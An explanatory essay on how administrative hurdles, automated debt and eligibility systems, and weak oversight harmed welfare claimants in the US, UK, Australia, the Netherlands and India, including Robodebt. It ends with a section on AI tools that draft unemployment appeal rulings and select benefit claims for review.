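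| Share who give up after hanging up | Hang-ups per day | Total calls per day | Calls that end in a hang-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (standard assumption) | 60 | 600 | 10% |
| 25% | 240 | 780 | 31% |
| 10% | 600 | 1,140 | 53% |

The office loses 60 applicants a day in every row, but callers make nearly twice as many calls in the last row. If a quarter of the people who hang up stop trying, the office would have to answer about 584 calls a day instead of 540 to reduce hang-ups to 10 percent of calls.

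The full model includes two more groups who come back. Some callers get through but have to ring again a week or so later, after finding another document. Others get their benefits and must renew six months later, so an office that serves people better also creates more work for itself. Daw and colleagues fitted the model to records from four Missouri call centres and calculated the staff each would need to keep lost calls under 10 percent:

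| Calls per day | Actual staff | Standard formula | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 228 | 32.5 | 8 | 52 |
| 2,932 | 52 | 107 | 174 |
| 2,397 | 72 | 177 | 195 |
| 712 | 51 | 56 | 58 |

The standard formula gives the lower number each time, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The first row is the most striking but the least convincing. At about 21 minutes each, 228 calls would keep fewer than nine people busy, yet callers waited over four minutes at an office with 32.5 staff. Those staff were probably doing other work for much of the day, which could explain the wait without any redialling. The call centre data also didn't record who was ringing back, so the researchers had to assume how soon people redial and test a range of values for how often they give up. Evidence from the lawsuit leaves little doubt that people did redial. One plaintiff, Denise Davis, made about 15 attempts after her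 third application.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. The agency had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff, but in the model it could get the same result with 50 more if it halved the length of calls. With no new staff, it would have to cut calls by 75 percent or ask people to renew once a year instead of every six months. A 22-minute interview could hardly be done properly in under six minutes, so less frequent renewal looks like the better option. Some evidence suggests that asking for less information need not make payments less accurate. Fannin (2025), in *Can reducing administrative burdens increase benefit amounts?*, found that states made fewer payment errors when they required food-aid recipients to report less between renewals. Part of that difference may come from how errors are defined, since an unreported change doesn't count as an error if recipients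 didn't have to report it.

### Letting applicants choose the time

Los Angeles County used to assign each applicant an interview time by post, without asking when they were free. Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested an alternative on 64,798 online applications between October 2020 and May 2021. Everyone still got a scheduled interview, but a random three-quarters also got a text or email with a number they could call when it suited them. About half of that group called.

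| | Scheduled interview only | Option to ring as well |
|---|---|---|
| Approved within 5 days | 14% | 27% |
| Approved within 30 days | 49% | 55% |

The gap narrowed to 2.2 percentage points after five months, as people in the first group applied again or had their cases settled late. So about two-thirds of the people whom the new line helped would eventually have got food aid under the old procedure, but they would have lost some weeks of benefits and perhaps had to apply again. The remaining third would still have been without it when the study ended. Each extra month of food aid was worth about $450 to a household on average.

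The extra approvals went to people whose applications suggested they were eligible, and the effect was largest for those poor enough to qualify for emergency payments. The researchers found no sign that flexibility let in more ineligible people, which makes sense because everyone still had to complete the interview.

The Boulder County trial of text reminders was much smaller, with 1,554 applicants, but produced similar results. *Administrative Checkpoints, Burdens, and Human-Centered Design* (Kim, Herd and colleagues, 2024) reports that the texts raised the interview completion rate by 10 percentage points and the approval rate by 6 to 7. In a later survey, people who had received the texts were more likely to know that the interview was required. The paper also cites a study of renewals in San Francisco, where officials in effect assigned interview dates at random. People with a date near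 the deadline, who had little time to rearrange a missed appointment, were 22 percent less likely to renew.

On paper, Missouri applicants could already call for an interview when they liked, as in the Los Angeles test, but that flexibility only helps if someone answers the phone. In Los Angeles, callers waited two and a half minutes on average, and the county called applicants at a scheduled time if they hadn't called.

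The evidence for keeping the interview and making it easy to complete is better than the evidence for abolishing it. During the pandemic the federal government let local offices skip the interview. Heflin and Lopoo studied ten states where counties run the programme and found that the 27 percent of counties that skipped it had a 5 percent increase in their caseload, though it is unclear how many of the extra recipients were eligible. Giannella and colleagues cite an earlier study in which dropping the interview had no effect on approvals. They suggest that interviews stop some people from getting benefits but help others, because caseworkers catch mistakes in their forms. They also cite research on Indiana, where fewer people took part in welfare programmes after the state removed personal help.

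### Do hurdles screen out people who need less help?

Economists have a respectable argument for making benefits hard to get. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser pointed out that people who can earn good money lose more income by waiting in a long queue. If the benefit is small enough, better-off people will stay away, so the money will go to people who need it more and the government won't have to check anyone's income. Economists call such a hurdle an ordeal.

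Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested the idea using closures of Social Security offices, where Americans can get help applying for disability benefits. The timing of the closures was effectively random, so they could compare areas that had just lost an office with areas that would lose one later. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, or 3.3 per ZIP code each quarter, but the number of people who got benefits fell by 16 percent, or 2.6 per ZIP code.

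By these figures, about half of applications succeeded before the closures. If every lost award belonged to someone who no longer applied, nearly 80 percent of the people deterred would have qualified. Some of those who lost awards may instead have applied without help and been rejected, which would also have kept eligible people out. The people most affected had little education and moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices, a problem similar to the one with Missouri's phone lines, seems to have mattered more than the longer journey.

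The theory assumes that an hour is the main thing an ordeal costs. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the same reasoning gives the opposite result if people with less ability find the hurdle harder. Suppose two people could get a benefit worth $200 to each of them. One earns $30 an hour, while the other could earn $8 and reads poorly:

| Hurdle | Cost to the higher earner | Cost to the lower earner | Who drops out |
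|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-hour queue | 10 × $30 = $300 | 10 × $8 = $80 | The higher earner |
| A difficult form | 2 hours × $30 = $60 | 30 hours × $8 = $240 | The lower earner |

Most modern hurdles involve paperwork more than waiting. HMRC's 73-question letter about Child Benefit, for example, required a lot of reading and record-keeping.

However, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) offered older people in Pennsylvania information and help with food-aid applications, and found that those who signed up as a result were less needy on average than people who enrolled on their own. The burden had therefore screened out people with less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted. The Los Angeles figures from before the trial also partly fit the theory. The county approved only a third of applications from working households, compared with just over half from unemployed ones, and workers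 missed more interviews.

But a person with less need may still be entitled to the benefit. The people who signed up in Pennsylvania were eligible too, so the hurdle had not prevented improper claims. It had just moved money from one group of eligible people to another by making the first group give up. A government that wants to spend less on people with moderate incomes can reduce their payments, which is easier to defend and doesn't depend on how well somebody reads. Asset tests fail for a simpler reason. According to Kim and colleagues, many states have dropped them for food aid because the tests found few ineligible people and made everyone else prove they had no savings.

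### Reporting work in Arkansas

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to require work from people on Medicaid. (This policy was separate from the algorithm that cut home care there.) Adults aged 30 to 49 had to work 20 hours a week, do another approved activity such as job training, or qualify for an exemption. Unless the state had excused them from reporting, they also had to report their work, activity or exemption every month, at first only through a website that closed every night.

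CBPP's *States’ Experiences Confirm Harmful Effects of Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that about 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal court stopped the policy in March 2019 by cancelling the federal government's approval. Some of them presumably were not working, which made them ineligible under the new rule, so the total alone doesn't show how many decisions were wrong.

The surveys are more informative. For *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), researchers telephoned 2,706 low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states in late 2019, and compared their answers with surveys from 2016 and 2018. MMIT's *Did Arkansas’ Medicaid Work Requirements Boost Employment?* gives the share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 who had Medicaid or subsidised private insurance:

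| Year | Share covered |
|---|---|
| 2016, before the rule | 70.5% |
| 2018, while the rule applied | 63.7% |
| 2019, after the court stopped it | 66.1% |

The researchers found no increase in employment during the policy or afterwards. People who had lost Medicaid reported more medical debt and delayed care.

The same team, led by Benjamin Sommers, estimated from its first survey in late 2018 that more than 95 percent of the people covered by the rule already met it or should have been exempt. So little changed because there was hardly anyone left for the rule to push into work. It mostly made people prove what they were already doing. Sommers told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2019) that people usually lost coverage because the process confused them or they had not heard of the rule.

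These are surveys, not a randomised trial, but the first study also looked at younger and older adults in Arkansas, who did not have to report, according to the Commonwealth Fund. A general decline in the state's economy or Medicaid programme would have affected these groups too.

Coverage losses came quickly, and the promised gain in employment had still not appeared by late 2019. The policy ran for less than a year, and people might have learned to use the system with more time. On this evidence, though, the monthly reports easily fail the test, because the benefit was about zero and the harm to eligible people was large.

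### Fingerprints for food in India

A hurdle meant to stop theft is easier to justify, because stolen food doesn't reach the poor either. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, households buy subsidised grain from licensed shops, and dealers sometimes keep part of the grain to sell privately. The state decided to make customers prove their identity with a fingerprint scan linked to the national identity system.

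*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2020), reports on a trial covering about 15 million people, in which the government introduced fingerprint scanners in randomly chosen areas first. The fingerprint check on its own did not reduce theft. It slightly increased the time and money the average household spent getting its grain, and it cut the amount received by 10 percent among households that had not yet registered an identity number with the programme.

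The fingerprint check failed to reduce theft because dealers were giving real customers less than they recorded, for example by handing over four kilos and recording five. A fingerprint can stop a dealer from inventing customers, but it doesn't verify the quantity handed over.

Later the state used the scanners' sales records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer's records implied that unsold grain remained in the shop, the state sent less the next time. Theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food families received. A dealer who had already illegally sold that grain had nothing to make up for the smaller delivery, so customers went short because of thefts months earlier.

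This second change was not part of the randomised trial, so the evidence for its effects is weaker. It does suggest that the scanners' data were of some use, and that the state could have made more use of them with less harm to families. For instance, it could have written off the missing stock at the start and reduced deliveries only for discrepancies that arose afterwards. It could also have fined dealers instead of sending less grain to their customers.

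### Renewing benefits without a form

Automation can also remove a hurdle. Since 2014, federal rules have required each state to try to renew a person's Medicaid using information the state already has, such as wage records and food-aid files, before asking the person for anything. If the data show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage and sends a letter confirming it; otherwise, it sends a form.

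Automatic renewal uses the same kind of data matching as Robodebt and the Child Benefit crackdown, but here the match can only help the claimant. If a record is wrong or missing, the claimant gets the form that everyone would have received without the software. For most people, that form protected nobody. Skipping it saves eligible people the paperwork and the state the work of processing it, although the state may renew a few people who no longer qualify.

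The method still needs correct rules. During the pandemic, states had to keep nearly everyone on Medicaid in return for extra federal money. When this requirement ended in 2023, states began checking the eligibility of tens of millions of people again. Some of their systems assessed whole households instead of individuals, which was a serious mistake because children can qualify at much higher incomes than their parents.

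Suppose a mother and her son live on 170 percent of the official poverty line, in a state that covers adults up to 138 percent and children up to 200 percent. The wage record shows that the son still qualifies. A system that tests each person renews him and sends a form about his mother. A system that tests the household can't renew both of them, so it sends one form and cuts off both if she doesn't return it. She may well ignore the form because she knows, correctly, that she earns too much to qualify herself.

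In September 2023 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had this problem, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back. The states had to pause these cut-offs until they fixed their systems. They already had the information needed to renew the children and only had to check each person's eligibility separately, so the mistake did not justify going back to forms for everyone.

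### The work requirements due in January 2027

A budget law signed in July 2025 will bring back a version of the Arkansas rule across most of the country. By January 1, 2027, states that extended Medicaid to more low-income adults under the Affordable Care Act must require most of those aged 19 to 64 to work, study, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Parents of children aged 13 or under are exempt, as are medically frail people and several other groups. The law also makes states check these adults' eligibility every six months instead of once a year. The federal government can give a state until the end of 2028 if the state is making a good-faith effort to comply. Nebraska announced that it would start early, in May 2026.

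The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that the work requirement would leave about 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Much will depend on how many people have to report anything. The law tells states to use the data they already have where possible, and to give people 30 days to respond before ending their coverage. Arkansas also used existing records to excuse some people from reporting, so using them does not guarantee that eligible people will keep their coverage.

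As in Michigan, employers usually report pay by the quarter, so wage records can't show how many hours someone worked in a given month. The law makes this easier by also accepting monthly earnings of at least $580, which equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. If a waiter earned $3,000 in a quarter, he averaged $1,000 a month. A state could reasonably accept that average without asking him for more proof, even though he might have earned nothing in one of the months. It would be much less reasonable to end someone's coverage because of a $500 average, since that person might have earned $1,500 in the one month that counted.

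People who clean houses for cash or drive for an app often don't appear in wage records. They will probably have to send in proof themselves, and a state that wants to avoid repeating Arkansas's results will need enough staff to answer their calls.

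## How the failures got past oversight

Between 2015 and 2019, Robodebt came before a Cabinet committee, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a Senate committee and hundreds of tribunal hearings, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income the whole time. Officials hid the facts from some of these bodies, and where the facts did come out, nobody had to act on them.

### The sentence added to the Cabinet submission

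Australia's Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and wanted the new scheme, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law. In December 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that the law did not support using averaged income in this way. In February 2015, Human Services sent a brief on the plan to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, noting that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Morrison told the departments to develop the plan further.

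Senior officials generally believed that a measure needing new legislation was less likely to go ahead, because the government did not control the Senate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reconstructed what they did next. On February 26 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services that the way officials calculated income could not change without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, assured two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging. He then deleted averaging from the draft and added a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". On March 25 a Cabinet committee approved the plan along with the portfolio's other budget proposals, 51 in all.

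The plan had not really changed. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, but the plan in the submission was to investigate about 867,000 over three years. Anyone who knew the department's manual capacity could have seen that this was impossible without a new method. The cost estimates also assumed that the department would average the income of everyone who did not reply.

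Withnell told the anti-corruption investigators that he had expected officers to average incomes only as a last resort, after a full manual investigation. They did not believe him, because this would have meant asking Cabinet to approve a plan that nobody had designed or costed. They thought he had acted mostly out of exhaustion, and concluded that he had given in to his superior's demands "in favour of a quieter life". Witnesses described her as a bully who would not hear bad news.

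Several Social Services officials were not fooled. They could see that the plan still depended on averaging, and they kept warning Human Services about the law until shortly before the committee met. Then they, or someone above them, accepted or stopped resisting the argument that averaging was lawful if people had a chance to reply first. The investigators thought that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the plan at this point, or at least forced the government to change the law.

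The public could not check any of this for years. AUSPUBLAW's *Commissioner Holmes’ Revolution?* describes how the government used the exemption for Cabinet documents to refuse requests for the brief to Morrison. Meanwhile, the government defended averaging as an unfortunate result of people failing to respond, although the brief showed that officials had planned to use it from the start.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

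The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 after weeks of bad press. On February 19 the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. The department had unfavourable advice from 2014 and month-old advice that allowed it to act on an average if somebody did not reply. The Royal Commission later found that the lawyer who wrote the newer advice had been under pressure.

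Staff drafted a reply at 11 a.m. on February 23 that enclosed both, but the version sent at 4:21 p.m. enclosed only the favourable one. Nobody could remember making the change, but Wilson conceded to the anti-corruption investigators that she had probably made or ordered it.

The Ombudsman's office asked for the missing advice by name the next day, February 24. It knew about the advice from the 2015 brief to Morrison, which Human Services had already given it. Social Services sent the advice on March 1 with an explanation, which Wilson had approved, that Human Services had since adjusted the plan to meet Social Services' concerns. But the plan the lawyers rejected in 2014, like the adjusted one, had given people a chance to respond before the department raised a debt.

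The Royal Commission blamed this deception for the failure of one of the best chances to end the scheme. But the anti-corruption investigators found that the Ombudsman's own legal team had worked out exactly how the averaging operated and concluded, in a draft appendix dated March 10, that the law did not authorise it. The appendix was missing from the report published in April, and the investigators found no explanation for its removal.

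The published report instead described the debts as "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. That is nearly true by definition, since dividing a yearly total by 26 always gives a correct fortnightly average. The department carried on for another two and a half years. Social Services lied to the Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman's office had reached the right answer anyway and did not publish it, which is at least as worrying.

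### Where the two inquiries disagree

In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter, which has since been released, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. It reconsidered after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and it published its findings on March 11, 2026, according to its press release, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). That was almost 11 years after Cabinet approved the scheme.

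| | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Knew the Cabinet submission was misleading and did not correct it | Serious corrupt conduct: he intentionally misled Social Services officials. He may not have meant to mislead Cabinet |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman at a January meeting, by holding back documents and by a false explanation | Serious corrupt conduct, for the missing advice and the false explanation but not for the meeting |
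| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt. She had relied on colleagues' accounts of events in 2015 |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice that her superiors did not want | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and kept the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
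| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known the submission was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | Not corrupt. He relied on officials to say whether the law had to change |

The two bodies differed partly because they asked different questions. The anti-corruption commission had to decide whether particular people had acted dishonestly or abused their office, and it pointed out that serious maladministration is often not corrupt. The commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme.

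The two bodies interpreted some of the evidence differently, though. The Royal Commission thought Morrison had been warned, because the February brief mentioned the need for legislation. The anti-corruption investigators replied that ministers on the committee dealt with a huge number of proposals in about six weeks, and that officials had not marked this one as needing a new law. No official who gave evidence to them recalled Morrison asking to avoid legislation. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says that this clears him of misleading Cabinet. It clears him of dishonesty, but the submission was still misleading. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme* summarises the Royal Commission's wider conclusion that ministers had failed in their duty to make sure the programme was lawful.

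The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson, who had both retired, for prosecution. It can compel people to answer questions at hearings, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them in a criminal trial. Without those answers, there was not enough evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. This is a drawback of compulsory questioning, but without such questioning the public might never have learned who removed the 2014 advice.

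### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

People who disputed a Robodebt demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first-tier hearings were private, usually with only the claimant present, and it did not publish the decisions. Either side could then take the case to a second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

The Royal Commission counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which members questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 in which they accepted it, according to Kyrou's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024). A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* puts the first figure at 424, but with either number the department lost about four times out of five. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your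 own obituary* reports that the decisions in the department's favour were also weaker, because they did not consider the relevant law.

Each loss for the department settled only one person's case. A first-tier decision did not bind the department in later cases or other tribunal members, who might not know about it. The government raised averaged debts against about 433,000 people, and the tribunal considered averaging for only about one in 800 of them.

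The best-known ruling came from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. In March 2017 he considered a debt of A$7,452 and held that an averaged figure was at most a reason to make enquiries. He had asked the department for submissions on the law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not address whether averaging was lawful.

Emails published by the National Anti-Corruption Commission show that the lawyer who reviewed the ruling for the department ticked boxes on a form indicating that it contained no error of law and raised no important legal or policy principle, so there was no reason to appeal. A later note added that the second tier would not decide differently. By April 19 the department had lost ten cases about debts from the online system, and its head of appeals wrote to colleagues: "If we aren't appealing then we are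 accepting the decision is correct". She was right, but the department complied with each ruling only in that person's case and kept averaging everyone else's income.

She later told the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports. That is about 33 decisions per person. In fairness, when a colleague emailed her the ruling one evening in March 2017, she urged him within minutes to escalate it.

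By 2018 the reason for not appealing was explicit. According to Kyrou, a recommendation made that May warned that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department also failed to tell tribunal members in later cases about Carney's decision, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. It defended itself by pointing out that not every member had rejected averaging. Murphy, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by either following the decisions that rejected averaging or appealing against them.

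The Administrative Review Council, which monitored how federal agencies made decisions, might have noticed the pattern. The Royal Commission thought the council could have followed the first-tier rulings and reported on them. The government cut the council's funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also funded Robodebt.

A new tribunal has replaced the old one, under a law that requires it to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and to tell ministers about recurring problems. Kyrou thinks these rules would have exposed Robodebt in 2017. He concedes that a department could still settle a case to avoid a ruling from the tribunal's senior panel, though the tribunal's president could raise the problem with ministers even then.

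### When a false debt counts as a saving

Managers at Human Services judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to the Royal Commission passages that Self Employed Australia reprints. Debts calculated from averaged income looked better on both measures than correct debts did.

Suppose the department reviews 1,000 people and 600 of them do not reply, which is the share that the 2015 pilot found. It averages their income, bills each of them A$2,000 and reports a saving of A$1.2 million. If half of them owe nothing, A$600,000 of the saving is false. A manager who asked the employers for pay records would complete fewer reviews and report only half as much money, so the more careful manager would appear to be failing. (Apart from the 60 percent, these numbers are invented.)

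Throughout 2016 officials told the minister about record numbers of reviews and large savings, and left out the problems that staff had reported. The Australian Public Service Commission later examined officials' conduct and noted that they were experienced and had excellent reputations, and that many had concentrated on one objective, saving money by reducing fraud. HMRC made a similar mistake in 2025, when it tracked savings but set no targets for how claimants fared.

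Savings figures like these are corrected only if people dispute their debts, and even then slowly. The Australian government refunded about A$750 million, but only years after officials had reported the savings. An agency could avoid most of the problem by not counting a debt as savings until it has confirmed the income with an employer or checked a random sample of similar debts.

Michigan's unemployment agency had a more direct incentive, because it collected penalties only if it found fraud. The fund that received the penalties grew from US$3.1 million to US$155 million.

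This does not show that anyone set out to accuse innocent people. The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in 2017, and the state later paid $20 million to settle the lawsuit. These sums equal about a quarter of the fund's growth, so unless the state kept a lot of money that it should have returned, most of the increase had other sources. But the growth should still have been a warning, because fraud was unlikely to have increased anything like fiftyfold. A legislator who looked at the balance might have asked what had changed, but a full fund looks like good news for the budget, so it does not usually prompt that question.

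### Warnings from inside

Centrelink staff knew early on that the debts were wrong. In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned managers about the data matching before it produced false debts. The employee's account, which Self Employed Australia's excerpts summarise, listed five main faults:

- The system counted the same income twice when it misidentified an employer.
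- It included income that the rules said to ignore.
- It miscalculated how much benefit people had received.
- It added the 10 percent penalty where none was due.
- Managers' instructions made it hard for officers to correct errors.

The last of these did the most to let the other four continue. Officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or the employer had already sent in. In Deanna Amato's case a year later, the officers who handled her debt had her fortnightly earnings reports on file but could not rely on them.

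Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, heard about the allegations on January 10. Within 15 minutes he had dictated a response for the journalist that did not mention incorrect debts. The department's media statement called the claims incorrect, but the department also introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide, and their deaths did not lead the department to review the whole scheme.

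Managers had blocked an earlier warning too. In July 2015, officials drafted a brief to tell the head of Human Services that 60 percent of people in the pilot had not responded and that the department was raising debts against them from matched tax data. The senior official whom Withnell feared decided not to send it.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority and now the minister responsible for compensating the affected families, wrote a memo about the parents in the CAF 11 investigation. She concluded that the authority had treated them wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. By then the highest court had changed its interpretation of the law, and many of the families had been in debt for years.

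Staff warnings can work. In Michigan they reached the agency's director, who had the power to turn off the automated fraud findings and did. In Australia they had to pass through managers who looked good when the scheme succeeded. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting frontline staff on new programmes and giving them a proper way to report problems. These are sensible recommendations, but a feedback form that went to the same managers would not have helped much.

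### What stopped the schemes

| Scheme | What ended the practice | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|
| UK Child Benefit suspensions | Calls from families, journalists and members of Parliament | Under 3 months |
| Michigan's automated fraud findings | Staff told the director | 22 months |
| Arkansas's first care algorithm | A lawsuit over how the state had adopted it | About 2 years |
| Robodebt | A test case | More than 4 years |
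| Idaho's budget formula | A class action | Nearly 5 years |
| Dutch all-or-nothing repayments | The highest court reversed its position | About 10 years |

With only six cases, chance may explain much of the order. But it probably matters that British families noticed at once when their Child Benefit did not arrive, and that HMRC could confirm the mistake from its own payroll records within days. Dutch parents, by contrast, faced debts for past years and a court that kept ruling against them.

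Publicity alone did not stop Robodebt. Wilkie (2023), in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, recalls warning ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016, when he was a member of Parliament whose constituents had received frightening letters. The press took up the story around the end of that year. The department paused the online system in January 2017 and fixed some of the screens and letters, but it kept the averaging.

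Amato's test case, which ended the scheme, took only about five months, from June to November 2019, but getting a test case to court took much longer. According to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), another claimant sued in February 2019, and the government wiped out that debt in May, just before the hearing, so the court had nothing left to decide. The government nearly did the same in Amato's case. A department can afford to do this many times, because cancelling one debt costs a few thousand dollars, while losing in public could cost more than a billion. Few claimants will find lawyers willing to continue once the debt is gone.

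Class actions are harder to end this way, as Idaho's department found, but they can also end without the facts coming out. The Australian government settled the Robodebt class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The claimants returned to court only in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had brought out the missing documents, according to their lawyers' timeline, reproduced by North Coast Voices.

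Auditors mostly examined these systems after the harm had occurred. Michigan's Auditor General reported in 2016, the year after the agency turned off its automated findings, and the National Audit Office examined Child Benefit after HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries. Even so, their reports are the best evidence of what went wrong in both cases, because the auditors checked individual files and compared the agencies' figures with the outcomes.

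### A watchdog needs its own evidence

The delay after the Ombudsman's inquiry did a lot of harm. By late January 2017, the online system had produced averaged debts for less than a quarter of the people who eventually received one. That share leaves out debts staff had raised by hand, but most people with averaged debts probably received them after the inquiry had begun.

The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers to obtain information, and a log of all communications during an inquiry. The government told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that it had carried out these recommendations. These measures make it riskier for an official to do what Wilson did. But an official who believes a bad argument will still pass it on, and by 2017 many people at Human Services seem to have believed that averaging was lawful.

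A second department had given the Ombudsman's office a document that mentioned the missing advice, so the office noticed the omission within a day. It had no similar way to check the debts. Its conclusion that they were accurate relied on the department's rules and data, which contained the disputed assumption that people earned the same amount every fortnight.

The Ombudsman could have chosen 50 averaged debts at random and asked those people or their employers for pay records. Amato's employer answered the department within a week. If even one in ten of the debts had been wrong, the chance of finding no wrong debts in a sample of 50 would have been only about 1 in 200, and the true share was probably much higher. The Ombudsman did suggest testing a sample, but it left this to the department, which had the most to lose from the result.

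## What changes when AI agents do the caseworker's job

The Ombudsman's staff would have had to write to dozens of employers to test 50 Robodebt debts. The department would have had to write to employers hundreds of thousands of times, the expense its planners wanted to avoid. AI agents could make this work much cheaper. These are systems built on AI models that use tools and records to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. An agent could detect that a yearly wage total doesn't fit someone's fortnightly reports, write to the employer, read the payslips that come back and close the case.

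The systems that benefit agencies described in 2026 do much less than this:

| Agency | What the system does | Its role | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's unemployment agency | Drafts rulings on appeals | Advises | The contract requires 90% accuracy |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Picks Universal Credit claims for review | Filters | Still a test |
| Same department | Flags requests for advance payments | Filters | About three times better than random selection |
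| Kansas Department of Labor | Transcribes calls and settles routine claims | Decides some cases | 90% of people can get help online |

### Drafting rulings in Nevada

Nevada's system comes closest to a caseworker's judgment. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how the agency holds unemployment appeal hearings by video and transcribes them. A Google AI tool then compares each transcript with earlier cases and state and federal law, and recommends a decision to the referee who rules on the appeal. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim.

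Nevada's unemployment agency had wanted to use an AI tool for appeals since summer 2024, but the tool wasn't accurate enough. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that by March 2026 the agency planned to start within weeks. The tool can draft a ruling in five minutes, and checking the draft takes another 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a referee needs between 10 minutes and several hours. An appeal that used to take 10 minutes would therefore take at least 15, and one that used to take three hours would take 35 minutes if half an hour is enough to check the draft.

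Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services doubts that careful review of AI-drafted rulings would save time. "The time savings they're looking for only happens if the review is very cursory," she said, as quoted by Okemwa in *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*. That is a little too strong, because a referee who ran the hearing already knows the case and can probably check a ruling faster than write one. But a referee who starts from the draft and didn't hear the witnesses would need to read the whole file to catch a serious mistake.

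A mistake that the referee misses may be permanent. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada district court can't substitute its judgment for the referee's.

The 90 percent target means that state workers have to judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. As a hypothetical example, if the tool handled 10,000 appeals at that rate and referees caught four out of five mistakes, 200 rulings would still be wrong. That might be better or worse than referees do alone. The agency tested the tool on old appeals, so it mostly measured whether the tool agreed with officials. To find out whether the tool improves on their decisions, someone would have to check how often the officials were wrong.

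Nevada's original reason for hurrying has also weakened. The state had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in summer 2024, but officials say the pandemic backlog has since subsided.

### Choosing whom to review in Britain

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and pensions to about 23 million people. Its staff run "targeted case reviews" of claims that seem likely to be wrong for Universal Credit, the department's main benefit for people of working age. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department is testing an AI model to pick claims for these reviews and says that staff will make every decision.

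In October a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed by characteristics such as age and race. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, since a case review is not a fraud investigation, but it means that a model can select people for review without those selections appearing in the figures the member wanted.

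A review can harm a claimant even if the payment never changes. A disabled woman with a history of suicidal thoughts said the DWP had "destroyed" her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim (Disability News Service, *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, 2026). The department could easily prevent some of this harm by limiting how often it reviews the same claimant after finding nothing wrong, whether a person or a model selects claims for review.

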